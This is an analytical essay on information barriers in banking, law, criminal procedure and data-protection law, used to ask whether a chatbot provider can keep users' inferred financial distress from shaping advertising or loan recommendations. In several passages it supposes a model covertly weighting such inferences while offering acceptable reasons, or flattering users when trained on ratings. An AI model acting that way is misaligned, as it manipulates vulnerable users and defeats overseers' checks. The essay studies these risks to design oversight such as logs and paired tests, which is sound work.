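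Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, list eight studies, including Martin and Chen's, that found breaches in various settings. None of the eight used data from after 2013. They also describe a later study by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023), which covered 2012 to 2017 and found that traders at a bank earned higher returns on a company's shares after the bank had lent to it than on other shares. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) looked for leaks from investment banks to their affiliated trading desks and found none.

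### A barrier that seems to hold

Lee and colleagues tested a different barrier with newer data. Many banking groups own both investment funds and dealers, which trade currencies with customers. A dealer learns a lot from its customers' orders, and a fund in the same group could profit from that information. American rules require a barrier between a group's dealers and its funds, but the funds have no such barrier between each other.

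The researchers obtained records of about 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024, covering nearly the whole market. Israeli regulators do not enforce these barriers, so a bank did not incriminate itself by reporting its trades to them. Enforcement came from abroad, mainly from the SEC.

The team looked for days when a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, in the top 0.1% of its trades by value, on the theory that firms trade most when they know something valuable. If the dealer tipped off its sister fund, the fund should trade more than usual at about the same time. Other funds may also trade more because of public news, so the researchers used funds with no connection to the dealer as a control group. In simplified form, the estimated leak is

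L = (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀),

where *A* is the average trading volume of affiliated funds, *U* is that of unrelated funds, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the large trade. The team measured volume in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each firm's trading normally varies from day to day. Their December 2024 draft gives these results:

| Who might hear about the large trade | Barrier? | Extra trading, in standard deviations |
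|---|---|---|
| The dealer's sister funds | Yes | None detected; increases above 0.53 ruled out |
| Independent funds that often trade with the dealer | No | 0.76 |
| Dealers affiliated with a fund that made a large trade | Yes | None detected; increases above 0.082 ruled out |
| Independent dealers that often trade with that fund | No | 0.182 |
| Sister funds of a fund that made a large trade, with no dealers in common | No | 1.80 |

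The last row shows that funds under common ownership reacted strongly to each other's large trades when no barrier divided them. When the two funds also used some of the same dealers, the increase was 3.15. These groups appear quite willing to share information internally, so unwillingness probably doesn't explain the lack of any visible sharing between dealers and funds.

The result for independent trading partners is a check on the method. The researchers excluded any partner that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the five trading days afterwards, so the trade itself could not have produced the increase. They also repeated the test with medium-sized trades and saw no reaction, which supports the idea that the largest trades carry the valuable information. They found no leaks through the barrier between dealers and sister funds, either in crises or in calm periods,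 and this held for both hedge funds and other funds.

But the evidence on tips from dealers to their sister funds is weaker than the draft's confident language suggests. The increase among affiliates could be as high as 0.53, about 70% of the 0.76 increase among independent trading partners. The 0.76 estimate has a standard error of 0.132, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.50 to 1.02. The ranges for the two groups overlap slightly, so a substantial leak could have gone undetected. The evidence on tips from funds to dealers is much clearer, because the range for independent partners is about 0.13 to 0.24, well above the upper limit of 0.082 for affiliates.

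Another limitation is that the method detects a tip only if the recipient trades more shekels within a few days. It would miss a tip that led a fund to cancel a planned purchase. The researchers also left out options because there were too few trades to study.

### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Regulation became much stricter after the 2008 financial crisis, and most of the studies that found leaks used data from before the new rules or from the rules' early years. Lee and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differs from that of Haselmann and colleagues, whose data came from a period when the new rules were still taking effect.

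The studies also tested different barriers, which protected different kinds of information. A dealer's knowledge of a large currency order is useful for perhaps a few days, while a lender's knowledge that a borrower is in trouble can stay useful for months. An analyst could pick up the lender's knowledge from a colleague's tone of voice, and could use it with less risk of being caught. If a fund trades heavily just after its sister dealer does, compliance staff can find the record, but an analyst's unusually accurate forecast looks like the result of skill.

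The evidence doesn't establish that banks' barriers have stopped leaking. The newer evidence covers only one currency market and one pair of businesses, and none of these studies repeats Martin and Chen's test on recent loans.

Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, argues that barriers fail because markets do little to punish the banks responsible and outsiders find it very hard to detect or prove the use of confidential information. He proposes statistical analysis of trading as a remedy. His account implies that barriers should work best where outsiders can check behaviour, which fits the contrast between currency trades and earnings forecasts.

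### How barriers failed in the enforcement cases

The SEC's cases show how particular barriers failed. They are weaker evidence of how often barriers fail, because leaks that nobody noticed never became cases.

The best-known failure had more to do with pay and loyalty than with secrecy. During the dot-com boom, research analysts at large banks published favourable reports on companies whose investment-banking business their employers wanted. Analysts could earn more by helping to win that business, which gave them a reason to mislead investors. This led to a court settlement in 2003, the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which eventually covered twelve firms. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists strict information barriers, funding for independent research and standard disclosures among the settlement's requirements. The settlement also required a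 chaperone for communications between analysts and bankers.

That settlement no longer binds the banks. Several of them asked to be released, arguing that later regulation had made the restrictions unnecessary (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025). On December 5, 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining requirements (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and the court has since approved the change.

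Many of the restrictions survive in Rule 2241 of FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Cook explains in *Time to Move On* that bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and that analysts' pay may not depend on what they contribute to investment banking. The rule covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not. It requires information barriers but lets each firm decide when it needs chaperones.

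Cook runs FINRA, so he is defending his own organisation's rules. He was replying to Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, who had warned that ending the settlement could corrupt research again. Cook's best evidence is a share offering proposed in 2014, when analysts at firms bound by the settlement and at a firm outside it improperly solicited business. The example shows that the settlement did not stop everyone, but not how many other analysts the chaperones had deterred.

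Separating pay from one source of revenue may also leave a similar incentive elsewhere. In a 2016 case described by Barrack and colleagues, Deutsche Bank based its analysts' pay partly on customers' assessments of them, which gave analysts a reason to please individual customers with information the public did not yet have. Gaps in the bank's rules made this easier. For instance, the rules treated a change in an earnings estimate as material only if it exceeded 10%, although the SEC thought many smaller changes would matter to investors. Training a chatbot on users' ratings carries a similar risk.

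Goldman Sachs had a rule against sharing unpublished research but held weekly "huddles" at which analysts discussed trading ideas with traders. The firm then passed ideas from these meetings to selected clients who paid it large commissions. The SEC found hundreds of cases in which an analyst changed a share's public rating within five business days of discussing the share at a huddle. Compliance staff attended only some of the meetings, and the firm's surveillance software did not flag suspicious trades that had made less than $650,000. Goldman paid a $22 million penalty in 2012.

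Merrill Lynch announced customers' orders to its traders over an internal loudspeaker system. Some brokers who had no business need for the information left an open telephone line beside a loudspeaker so that outside day traders could listen and trade ahead of the orders. The firm had rules against trading on such information but none on who could use the system. In 2009 the SEC fined it $7 million and ordered it, among other things, to put up signs reminding staff that orders were confidential. Barrack and colleagues drily take the signs as evidence that the SEC didn't know how to solve the problem either.

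Inside information can also reach a bank's brokers through customers. In a 2014 case, a customer told a Wells Fargo broker that a private equity firm was about to buy Burger King, and the broker made $175,000 by trading on the news. No internal barrier could have kept the customer from telling him. Compliance staff noticed the trades and knew that he worked in Burger King's home city and had bought shortly before the announcement, but they closed the review without questioning him. The firm also kept no records of reviews that ended without findings, so it could not show that its checks were meaningful.

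### Virtu and the missing access log

The case against the trading firm Virtu is the closest of these to a technology company's situation, because it concerned access to a database. Virtu Americas executed orders for large institutions and traded for its own profit. According to Tiger Brokers' *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*, the firm handled about a quarter of American retail investors' market orders at the time and told customers that it kept its businesses separate.

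The SEC alleged that the separation did not exist from January 2018 to April 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC’s Client Trade Data Case* (2025) reports the allegation that "virtually all employees" could use a generic username and password, widely shared within the firm, to see customers' names, the securities they traded, and the prices and volumes. Investment Executive reported that the SEC also alleged Virtu did not track who opened the data, so the firm could not determine whether its traders had used it.

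In a settlement approved by a court on December 2, 2025, Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and an order not to violate the law on information barriers, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The SEC dropped its other claims, including negligent fraud claims that a court had already declined to throw out, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

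Virtu's customers never learned whether anyone had exploited their data, and because the log was missing, the SEC had little way to find out. The SEC could still act because an inadequate barrier is itself a violation. If the law had required proof of misuse, Virtu would have benefited from keeping no records.

A database can keep a log of who accesses secret information. In *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models*, Anderson (2026) asks what happens when that information is inside an AI model instead. He thinks legal doctrine has largely not addressed this question.

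### Conditions that went with success

The barrier between currency dealers and their sister funds had several advantages that a chatbot provider would have to reproduce or replace. No study varied them one at a time, so the evidence for each is suggestive.

**An outside enforcer.** Two businesses with the same owner both gain from sharing a secret, so neither has a reason to complain or sue. In the shekel data, affiliated businesses appeared to keep secrets only where a regulator required it. Sister funds, which had the same owners but no such requirement, showed the strongest signs of sharing. This is the best-supported condition. The evidence suggests that a provider's private promise to separate its advertising business from its assistant deserves less trust than the same promise enforced by a regulator.

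Every trade has a time, price, size and account, so an investigator can compare it with what the firm knew. A chatbot's answers are just as easy to store, but it is harder to tell whether a sales motive shaped them.

**Logged crossings.** Banks let information cross the barrier when it has to, and they ask staff to record when it does. The Virtu and Wells Fargo cases show how little anyone can establish without records. Logging works well for the data feed and the staff route, because software can record each time an advertising system or an employee reads a conversation, but it doesn't help with the answer route.

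**Separate pay** gives an analyst less to gain from helping to win banking deals, because the analyst's bonus does not depend on them. In the earlier arithmetic, it removes the commercial part of the reward, so the secret loses its value to the person who holds it. This is the only one of the four conditions that could work on someone who already knows the secret, which makes it the most relevant to an answering model. But it has the least evidence here, because regulators adopted it together with barriers, disclosures and chaperones. The Deutsche Bank case also shows that another part of the pay formula can bring the problem back.

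### Breaking firms up instead

If common ownership creates the temptation, a government could forbid it. The United States did so from 1933 to 1999 under the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial banking from investment banking. Israel still forbids its holding companies to own both a dealer and another kind of investment firm, and none of the Israeli dealers in the shekel data had a sister fund. The Volcker Rule, adopted after the 2008 crisis, is milder and bars banks from most trading for their own profit. Its purpose was financial stability, but Tuch argues that it will probably also reduce the harm from leaky barriers, since a bank that cannot trade for its own profit has less use for its clients' confidential information.

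The case for separation is strongest where leaks are hard to detect. Inspectors in 2012 could not trace informal conversations, and Martin and Chen found signs of leaks that no compliance department had reported. Two companies with different owners and offices have fewer informal conversations with each other, and each has less to gain from enriching the other.

Defenders of large banking groups reply that separation loses benefits. According to the summary of Martin and Chen's work, policymakers arguably prefer broad banks because they withstand shocks better. The summary gives the collapse of the specialised investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers as background. *Insider dealing and the Chinese wall*, a thesis on the British and wider debate, also treats regulation as a trade-off between the economic benefits of conglomerates and the greater scope they create for misusing information.

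A stronger objection comes from the shekel data, in which independent funds reacted to the large trades of dealers they did business with, while the dealers' own sister funds, behind their barriers, showed no detectable reaction. If a bank sold its fund business and the fund became an ordinary customer of the dealer, information might flow more freely than before, because a commercial relationship can create a new motive for sharing even as separate ownership removes an old one. Similarly, an AI company that sold its advertising business could keep supplying it with users' conversations under a contract, and the buyer would have a strong incentive to pay for them.

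## Screens and bans on use in legal practice

A lawyer who changes firms still knows former clients' secrets, and the new firm may already represent the other side. Courts and bar associations have had to decide when an access bar can keep the lawyer's new colleagues from learning those secrets. They have also had to decide when to trust someone who already knows a secret to obey a use bar, which forbids using it. A chatbot that has read a user's message already has the information, so use bars are the closer comparison.

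### Screening a lawyer who changes firms

Suppose a lawyer defends a manufacturer in a lawsuit for a year and then joins the firm that is suing it. The lawyer can't switch sides in the lawsuit, and American ethics rules normally extend that ban to everyone at the new firm, on the assumption that colleagues share what they know. A *screen* lets the firm keep the case by isolating the new lawyer from it.

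The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that each state can adopt, change or ignore. Rule 1.0(k), which the D.C. Bar quotes, defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.10* (2023), a firm must screen a lawyer who joins from another firm in time and give that lawyer no part of the fee from the case. It must also promptly notify the former client in writing, so the client can check the firm's compliance. The screened lawyer and a partner must certify compliance at reasonable intervals if the former client asks, and again when the screening ends.

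A screen can't take back what a lawyer has already told a colleague, so its timing matters. The North Carolina State Bar's *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening* advises firms to send the notice before any confidential information leaks, even by accident, and warns that otherwise adequate procedures may not be enough if they start too late.

The fee rule resembles separate pay for bank analysts, since it gives the screened lawyer less to gain from revealing confidential information. But some states apply it loosely. Under North Carolina's comments on its rule, as published by Justia, the screened lawyer may keep a salary or partnership share set by a prior independent agreement, and the comments do not specifically forbid receiving part of the fee from the screened matter. A partner whose share rises with the firm's profits therefore still gains when the firm wins.

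The written notice makes the person with the most to lose responsible for checking that the screen is followed. Virtu's customers had no comparable way to check who was reading their trading data. The California Lawyers Association (2023) says a court may also consider physical separation, limits on access to the case file, what the firm has told its staff, penalties for violations, and monitoring.

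Lawyers have never agreed that screens work. According to the D.C. Bar, the ABA adopted its screening amendment by only 226 votes to 191. New York has traditionally disqualified the whole firm instead, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Can Ethical Screens Resolve Conflicts of Interest?* In a 2015 case that Bernabe reported on his legal-ethics blog, a firm had hired a paralegal from another firm, and the judge found its screen ineffective even though it matched or exceeded screens that other courts had approved. Leaks through a screen leave little evidence, so neither side can cite a reliable failure rate.

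### A wall put up for the occasion

In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, examined a much more elaborate barrier. Between 1996 and 1998 the accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a major lawsuit. Some 168 of its people worked on his affairs and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it.

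KPMG also audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired. In the summer of 1998, after he had fallen out of favour, the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds. This work was likely to lead to the prince, but KPMG accepted it without telling him or asking for his consent.

The firm staffed the new project with people who confirmed that they knew nothing confidential about the prince. It gave them a restricted room in a separate building and their own file servers. It deleted the electronic records of the earlier work, and its solicitors held the paper ones. The solicitors also interviewed everybody on the new team. They contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, and all of them confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. They could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

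The Lords still stopped KPMG from continuing. According to *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a digest of the case, they did so because KPMG had built the wall ad hoc inside a single department, and the two teams were large, with changing members who were used to working with each other. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, contrasted this with financial firms, where he expected barriers to be permanent.

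Under the court's test, the former client must first show that the firm holds his confidential information, that he has not agreed to its disclosure, and that it may be relevant to new work for someone whose interests may conflict with his. The firm must then show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people doing the new work. A risk counts if it is real rather than fanciful, even if it is not substantial. Lord Millett adapted a Canadian formula, replacing "all reasonable" measures with "effective" ones, so a firm that takes all reasonable measures but leaves a real risk still fails the test.

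Another of the judges, Lord Hope, said the court should step in before any information leaked, because afterwards it may be very difficult to prove how it got out, who passed it on and what harm followed. The former client would have to prove all this from outside the firm.

Three months later the High Court of Justice, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), applied the test to a smaller group. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping investors sue another firm, Pannell Kerr Forster, for negligent auditing when the two firms announced a merger. Only four accountants, one of whom had since left, and perhaps a couple of secretaries knew the investors' secrets.

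The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person has a 99.9% chance of never letting any of it slip, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person slips is about 15% with 168 people and 0.4% with four. But the judge, Mr Justice Laddie, did not accept that a small group made the risk fanciful. He also refused to make the investors describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will occur.

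The judge let the merger go ahead, but Robson Rhodes had to delete its electronic records, including backups, except for one copy on floppy disks at its solicitors' offices. The investors could send an independent auditor to inspect the computers, and the firm would pay for the inspection if the auditor found a breach. An auditor could not inspect what the three remaining accountants knew, so until the lawsuits ended, they were barred from working in the same premises as anyone involved in the disputed audits or the litigation, and from having any professional contact with them.

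The investors had argued that Lord Millett's remark about ad hoc walls ruled out any barrier built after the problem arose. Laddie disagreed and said the crucial question was "will the barriers work?" Later courts have accepted some barriers on that basis. *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* lists a 2006 case in which the Court of Appeal refused to stop a law firm from acting against a former client.

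### Government filter teams

When prosecutors seize a lawyer's files, attorney-client privilege bars them from reading clients' confidential communications with the lawyer. The US Department of Justice therefore uses *filter teams*, also known as taint teams, of government staff from outside the investigation. They sort the files and keep privileged ones from the prosecutors.

In *United States v. Under Seal* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit considered a search of a Baltimore law firm. Agents copied about 52,000 emails belonging to one partner. Only 116 were to or from the client under investigation or mentioned his surname. Many of the rest concerned other clients, some of whom the same U.S. Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting for unrelated crimes.

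The filter team appeared to be adequately separated from the investigation. Its lawyers worked in the Greenbelt office, while the prosecutors on the case worked in Baltimore, and nobody on the team had any other role in the investigation. The team could send documents it judged unprivileged to the prosecutors without asking the law firm or a judge. Before passing on documents that were or might be privileged, it had to ask the partner's lawyer to agree, and go to court if the lawyer and the team disagreed.

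The appeals court rejected the arrangement for three main reasons. Deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, but the magistrate judge had handed it to the government, which had a stake in the result. She had also approved the team before the search, after hearing only from the prosecutors, so she could not have known how many unrelated emails it would read. And she had shown no sign of weighing the principles that protect clients' confidences. The appeals court assigned the review to her instead of the team.

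Filter teams had also let potentially privileged material through before. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, one team gave investigators tapes of his conversations with his lawyers. In a more recent Maryland case, another team passed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors, who looked at some of them. The appeals court attributed such failures to neglect, malice and honest disagreement about what counts as privileged. A team that works for prosecutors may take a narrower view of privilege than the client would.

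A filter team keeps prosecutors from seeing the other clients' emails, but its own members have read those emails and are only forbidden to act on them. The court doubted that this ban would work, since the tax and drug agents on the team might find it hard to keep evidence of other crimes from their own superiors. An order to ignore the emails would not have settled the matter, because the agents would still have known what was in them. A system that reads chatbot conversations for signs of vulnerability so that it can withhold advertisements is in the same position as the filter team.

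Filter teams were still in use after the ruling, according to Ballard Spahr (2022). The Third Circuit distinguished the Baltimore case in *United States v. Scarfo*, according to For the Defense. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, allowed a filter team in 2021 under a procedure that gave the documents' owners the first chance to identify privileged material. A lawyer complained in Kirkland & Ellis' *'Evolution' Of Controversial Filter Teams Practice Is Underway* (2023) that defendants' treatment now depends on where prosecutors indict them.

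Filters can also hold back too much. Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Tainted Practice?* describes the 2021 fraud trial of the lawyer Michael Avenatti, which ended in a mistrial because a filter team did not hand over evidence that could have helped his defence. The judge found no wilful misconduct. Hiding a user's circumstances from a chatbot carries the same risk of withholding information that would help the user.

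In 2026 judges in Virginia, also in the Fourth Circuit, extended the objection to a journalist's files. The FBI had searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, while investigating a government contractor accused of illegally keeping classified material. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026), the magistrate judge, William Porter, compared a government search team to a fox in charge of the newspaper's henhouse and ordered the court to search the devices itself. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld this on May 4. He relied partly on the Privacy Protection Act, which limits searches of journalists' materials, so the ruling does not rest solely on the objection to filter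 teams. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026) shows that the court began its own review on May 18.

### Two clients and one adviser

Physically separating staff does not help when a single adviser knows both clients' secrets. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* discusses several British cases in which the law in effect required one person to keep clients' information separate in their own mind. In *Kelly v Cooper*, an estate agent in Bermuda was selling two neighbouring houses for different owners, and the businessman Ross Perot wanted both. One owner could have asked for more if he had known about Perot's interest in the other house. The court held that the agent was entitled to keep the other owner's information confidential. But the first owner had asked the agent whether Perot might raise his offer, and it is hard to see how the agent could have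 answered fully without drawing on that confidential information.

*Omega Trust v Wright Son & Pepper* shows how hard it can be to define "use", because a firm of solicitors had to act on confidential information without revealing it. The firm had acted for a Mr Sharif, who didn't pay their fees. A lender then hired them for a loan to Sharif's company, with Sharif as personal guarantor. The judge held that the solicitors did not have to tell the lender about Sharif's record of late payment, but that they were negligent in not checking whether he was facing bankruptcy, because they knew about his finances.

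The article argues that the judge got this wrong, since information confidential to one client should not be used for another. Acting on the information can also reveal it. The bankruptcy search cost only £1, but if the lender had asked why the solicitors wanted it, any honest answer would have exposed Sharif. Banks keep their watch lists secret for the same reason. A chatbot that stops showing loan advertisements to people it infers are desperate could also reveal that inference to anyone who can see which conversations lack them.

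### Jurors told to disregard what they heard

Judges often tell jurors to disregard evidence they should never have heard, such as a confession the police obtained illegally. This instruction is the simplest form of a ban on use, and psychologists have tested it many times, mostly with volunteers acting as jurors.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch, Culhane and McWethy, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors may have complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

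The reason given for excluding evidence also matters. Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, gave 81 mock jurors a summary of a murder trial. Some read about an incriminating wiretap that the judge had excluded, either because it was unreliable or because the police had obtained it illegally. Those told it was unreliable voted much like people who had never heard of it. Those told it was illegal were more likely to convict and found the later evidence more incriminating. With about 20 people in each group, the study is too small to measure the difference precisely, but the pattern makes sense because people find it easier to disregard information they no longer believe.

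That is a problem for a ban on using a chatbot's inferences to sell things. An inference that someone is anxious and short of money may be accurate, and the ban has nothing to do with its reliability. The instruction also fails without a financial motive, since jurors gain nothing from a conviction. These experiments can't predict how well a language model would follow an instruction to disregard something, but they do show that giving the instruction is no evidence that anyone has obeyed it.

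The effect on later evidence also makes compliance harder to check. A juror may sincerely think the fingerprints alone justified the verdict, even though the wiretap made them look more convincing. Similarly, a model that had inferred distress could give an acceptable reason for recommending a loan, even though the inference had affected how it weighed that reason.

### Keeping informed lawyers out of certain work

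Patent courts restrict what people may do after they have seen confidential information. When one company sues another over a patent, its lawyers may receive the rival's confidential plans as evidence, and some of those lawyers may also write patent applications for their client. A lawyer who knows what the rival is about to launch could word a pending application so that it covers the new product, perhaps without realising where the idea came from.

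To prevent this, a court can impose a *prosecution bar*, which lets lawyers who see the secrets continue with the lawsuit but forbids them from doing patent work on the same subject for a set period. ("Prosecution" here means applying for a patent and arguing with the patent office about it.) *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas* (2010) set the standard for such bars. Deutsche Bank wanted one to cover the lead trial lawyer for Island Intellectual Property, which was suing the bank, because he also handled Island's patent applications.

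The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, accepted that a lawyer might misuse information inadvertently, so the lawyer's honesty was not enough to settle the matter. It quoted an earlier court's view that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned".

The court did not want to bar every lawyer who had seen any secret, because clients would lose advisers they trusted. The party asking for a bar must show that four things reasonably match the risk: the information that triggers the bar, the activities it forbids, how long it lasts and the subjects it covers. Financial data would not normally trigger a bar, since it is of little use in drafting a patent, but plans for unreleased products are much riskier. The risk is high for lawyers who decide what a patent should claim and low for those who only pass on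 messages from the patent office. Individual lawyers can obtain exemptions if they have no significant part in deciding what to claim and the harm to their client would outweigh the risk to the rival.

A chatbot provider could copy this by forbidding any sales activity in a conversation that reveals financial distress. The model could still use the inference to explain debt advice, but it could not promote a lender, even a suitable one. As with a bank's restricted list, an auditor would only have to check whether the forbidden act took place. However, some users would miss a useful offer. The rule also depends on recognising distress, and it would not stop the model from nudging people in ways that don't look like promotion.

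### Proving that compelled testimony was not used

American criminal law has gone furthest in requiring people to prove that they have not used what they know. The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to give evidence against themselves, but prosecutors can compel them to testify by granting immunity. Under *transactional immunity*, the government can't prosecute the witness for the matters discussed. *Use immunity* is narrower and allows the government to prosecute as long as it doesn't use the testimony or anything derived from it.

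In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel a witness to testify if it grants use immunity. This immunity bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against the witness. If a witness reveals where he hid a ledger, prosecutors who find it that way can't introduce it against him, even if they never quote his testimony.

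The court enforced the ban through the burden of proof. A defendant only has to show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the prosecution. The government must then prove that each piece of its evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony. Prosecutors can't meet this burden just by swearing that they did not use the testimony.

This burden falls on the side that has the records. The defendant can't see how investigators came across a bank account, but the investigators should have dated notes. Without such notes the government loses, because it has failed to prove independence. If the burden were on the defendant, the same gap in the records would help the government.

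Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that the burden would protect witnesses. Information can pass through many people in an investigative agency with hundreds of employees, so even an honest prosecutor can't be sure that nobody used the testimony. He wanted transactional immunity, which removes the need to trace how testimony was used.

Oliver North's case shows how demanding the burden can be. In July 1987 North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, testified to Congress under immunity and on national television about secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The prosecutors had expected the publicity, so they filed evidence under seal before he spoke and avoided news coverage of the hearings. A jury convicted him on three charges in 1989.

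In *United States v. North* (1990), a federal appeals court set the convictions aside. The prosecutors had shielded themselves from the testimony, but many of their witnesses had not. Some had watched or read it, which might have refreshed their memories or changed how they described events. The court treated this influence as a forbidden use of the testimony, even if the witnesses were describing things they had seen themselves. It ordered the trial judge to review the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

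The court described two ways the government could clear a witness. One was to show that the witness had never been exposed to North's testimony, which amounts to proving an access bar. The other was to show that everything the witness said at trial was already on record before the exposure. Lawyers call such evidence "canned". North testified in July 1987, so his testimony could not have influenced a statement sealed that June.

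The government had little to offer for other evidence, because a witness can't reliably say which memories would have come back without help. Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented and thought the trial judge's precautions were sufficient. At the new hearing in 1991, Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and an important witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own. The prosecutor then dropped the case.

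Courts disagree about whether prosecutors may use immunized testimony in ways that never appear as evidence. In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), a prosecutor had read a defendant's immunized testimony without knowing that it was immunized. The appeals court held that the prosecutor could not have put it out of his mind while preparing the case, and ruled for the defendant. In *United States v. Mariani* (1988), another appeals court held that a tangential influence on a prosecutor's thinking did not bar a prosecution. The same disagreement would arise over a chatbot that recommended the same loan to everyone but emphasized how quickly the money would arrive when it inferred that a user was frightened.

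### What changes when the informed party is software

A provider can sometimes run a paired test of a model, giving sensitive information to only one of two identical copies and checking whether their commercial recommendations differ. No court could do this with McFarlane, because there was no otherwise identical McFarlane who had never heard North speak. A copy of a model saved before the exposure is also more useful than canned testimony, because it can answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time.

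How easily a provider can reset a model depends on where the information is stored. If it exists only in the current conversation, a new conversation starts without it. If memory software has saved it in a note, the provider can delete the note, much as Robson Rhodes deleted its files. If training has put the information into the weights, the provider may have to go back to an earlier version and train again without the data. The model is then more like the three accountants, whose knowledge nobody could delete, except that the provider may have kept a copy of the model from before it learned the information.

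After a reset, a fresh copy of the model may again conclude that the person asking about loans at one in the morning is desperate. *Kastigar* assumes that evidence can have an independent source, but here the permitted fact and the forbidden one come from the same words. The request for a loan is a legitimate reason to discuss lenders, and its phrasing reveals the distress. To prove that a recommendation depended only on the request, the provider would have to keep the request the same and vary the signs of distress. Sometimes that is impossible, because a message such as "I need money by Friday or I lose the flat" expresses the request and the distress together.

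The legal sanctions for breaching a screen don't transfer well to AI models. A screened lawyer who discloses confidential information may lose a job or a licence, and so may the partner who certified the screen. A model has no licence to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the provider and its managers. The rule against a screened lawyer sharing the fee has a closer equivalent, which is to keep revenue out of the reward that trains the model.

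*Bolkiah* and *Kastigar* put the burden of proof on whoever held the secret. Putting it on the provider would suit software well, since the provider has the logs, the saved versions and the means to run comparisons. But no court could review every answer from a popular chatbot line by line. At that scale, a provider could show at most that any effect of users' distress on its recommendations was below a stated amount, and a regulator would have to decide what amount was acceptable. Under Lord Millett's test, however, a real risk is unacceptable even if it is small.

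## Promises by technology companies to keep data to one purpose

When a website asks for a phone number to text a login code, most people assume it will use the number only for that. European law makes this assumption a rule, called *purpose limitation*. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. This is a use bar, meaning that it limits what the company may do with a number it already holds.

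Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one: how closely the two are related, the context in which the person gave the data, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Using a person's conversation about debt to sell them a loan would probably fail on most of these. But a company can get around the test by getting consent, or try to avoid it by stating a very broad purpose at the start. European privacy regulators warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague to count.

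The United States has no general rule of this kind. Its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so in privacy cases it often holds companies to what they told their users.

Technology companies have secretly broken such promises and openly rewritten them. Google also strained a separation between two of its teams because it wanted both to help meet the same revenue target.

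### Phone numbers given for account security

Facebook and Twitter both let advertisers upload lists of customers' phone numbers or email addresses, then showed advertisements to the accounts that matched. The more phone numbers a platform held, the more people an advertiser could reach.

Facebook collected some users' phone numbers for two-factor authentication, which confirms a login by sending a code to the user's phone. The government's complaint, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, alleged that from November 2015 to March 2018 the company did not effectively disclose that it would also use these numbers for advertising. Outside researchers Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019) helped expose the practice in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, using Facebook's own advertising tools to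 check whether advertisers could target a particular number. They found that advertisers could even reach people through numbers that only their friends had uploaded, as The Jakarta Post (2018) reported.

According to Fleishman's *Facebook Can Target Your Phone Number for Ads* (2018), Facebook admitted in September 2018 that it might use phone numbers provided for security to target ads. It defended the practice as part of giving people a more personalized experience.

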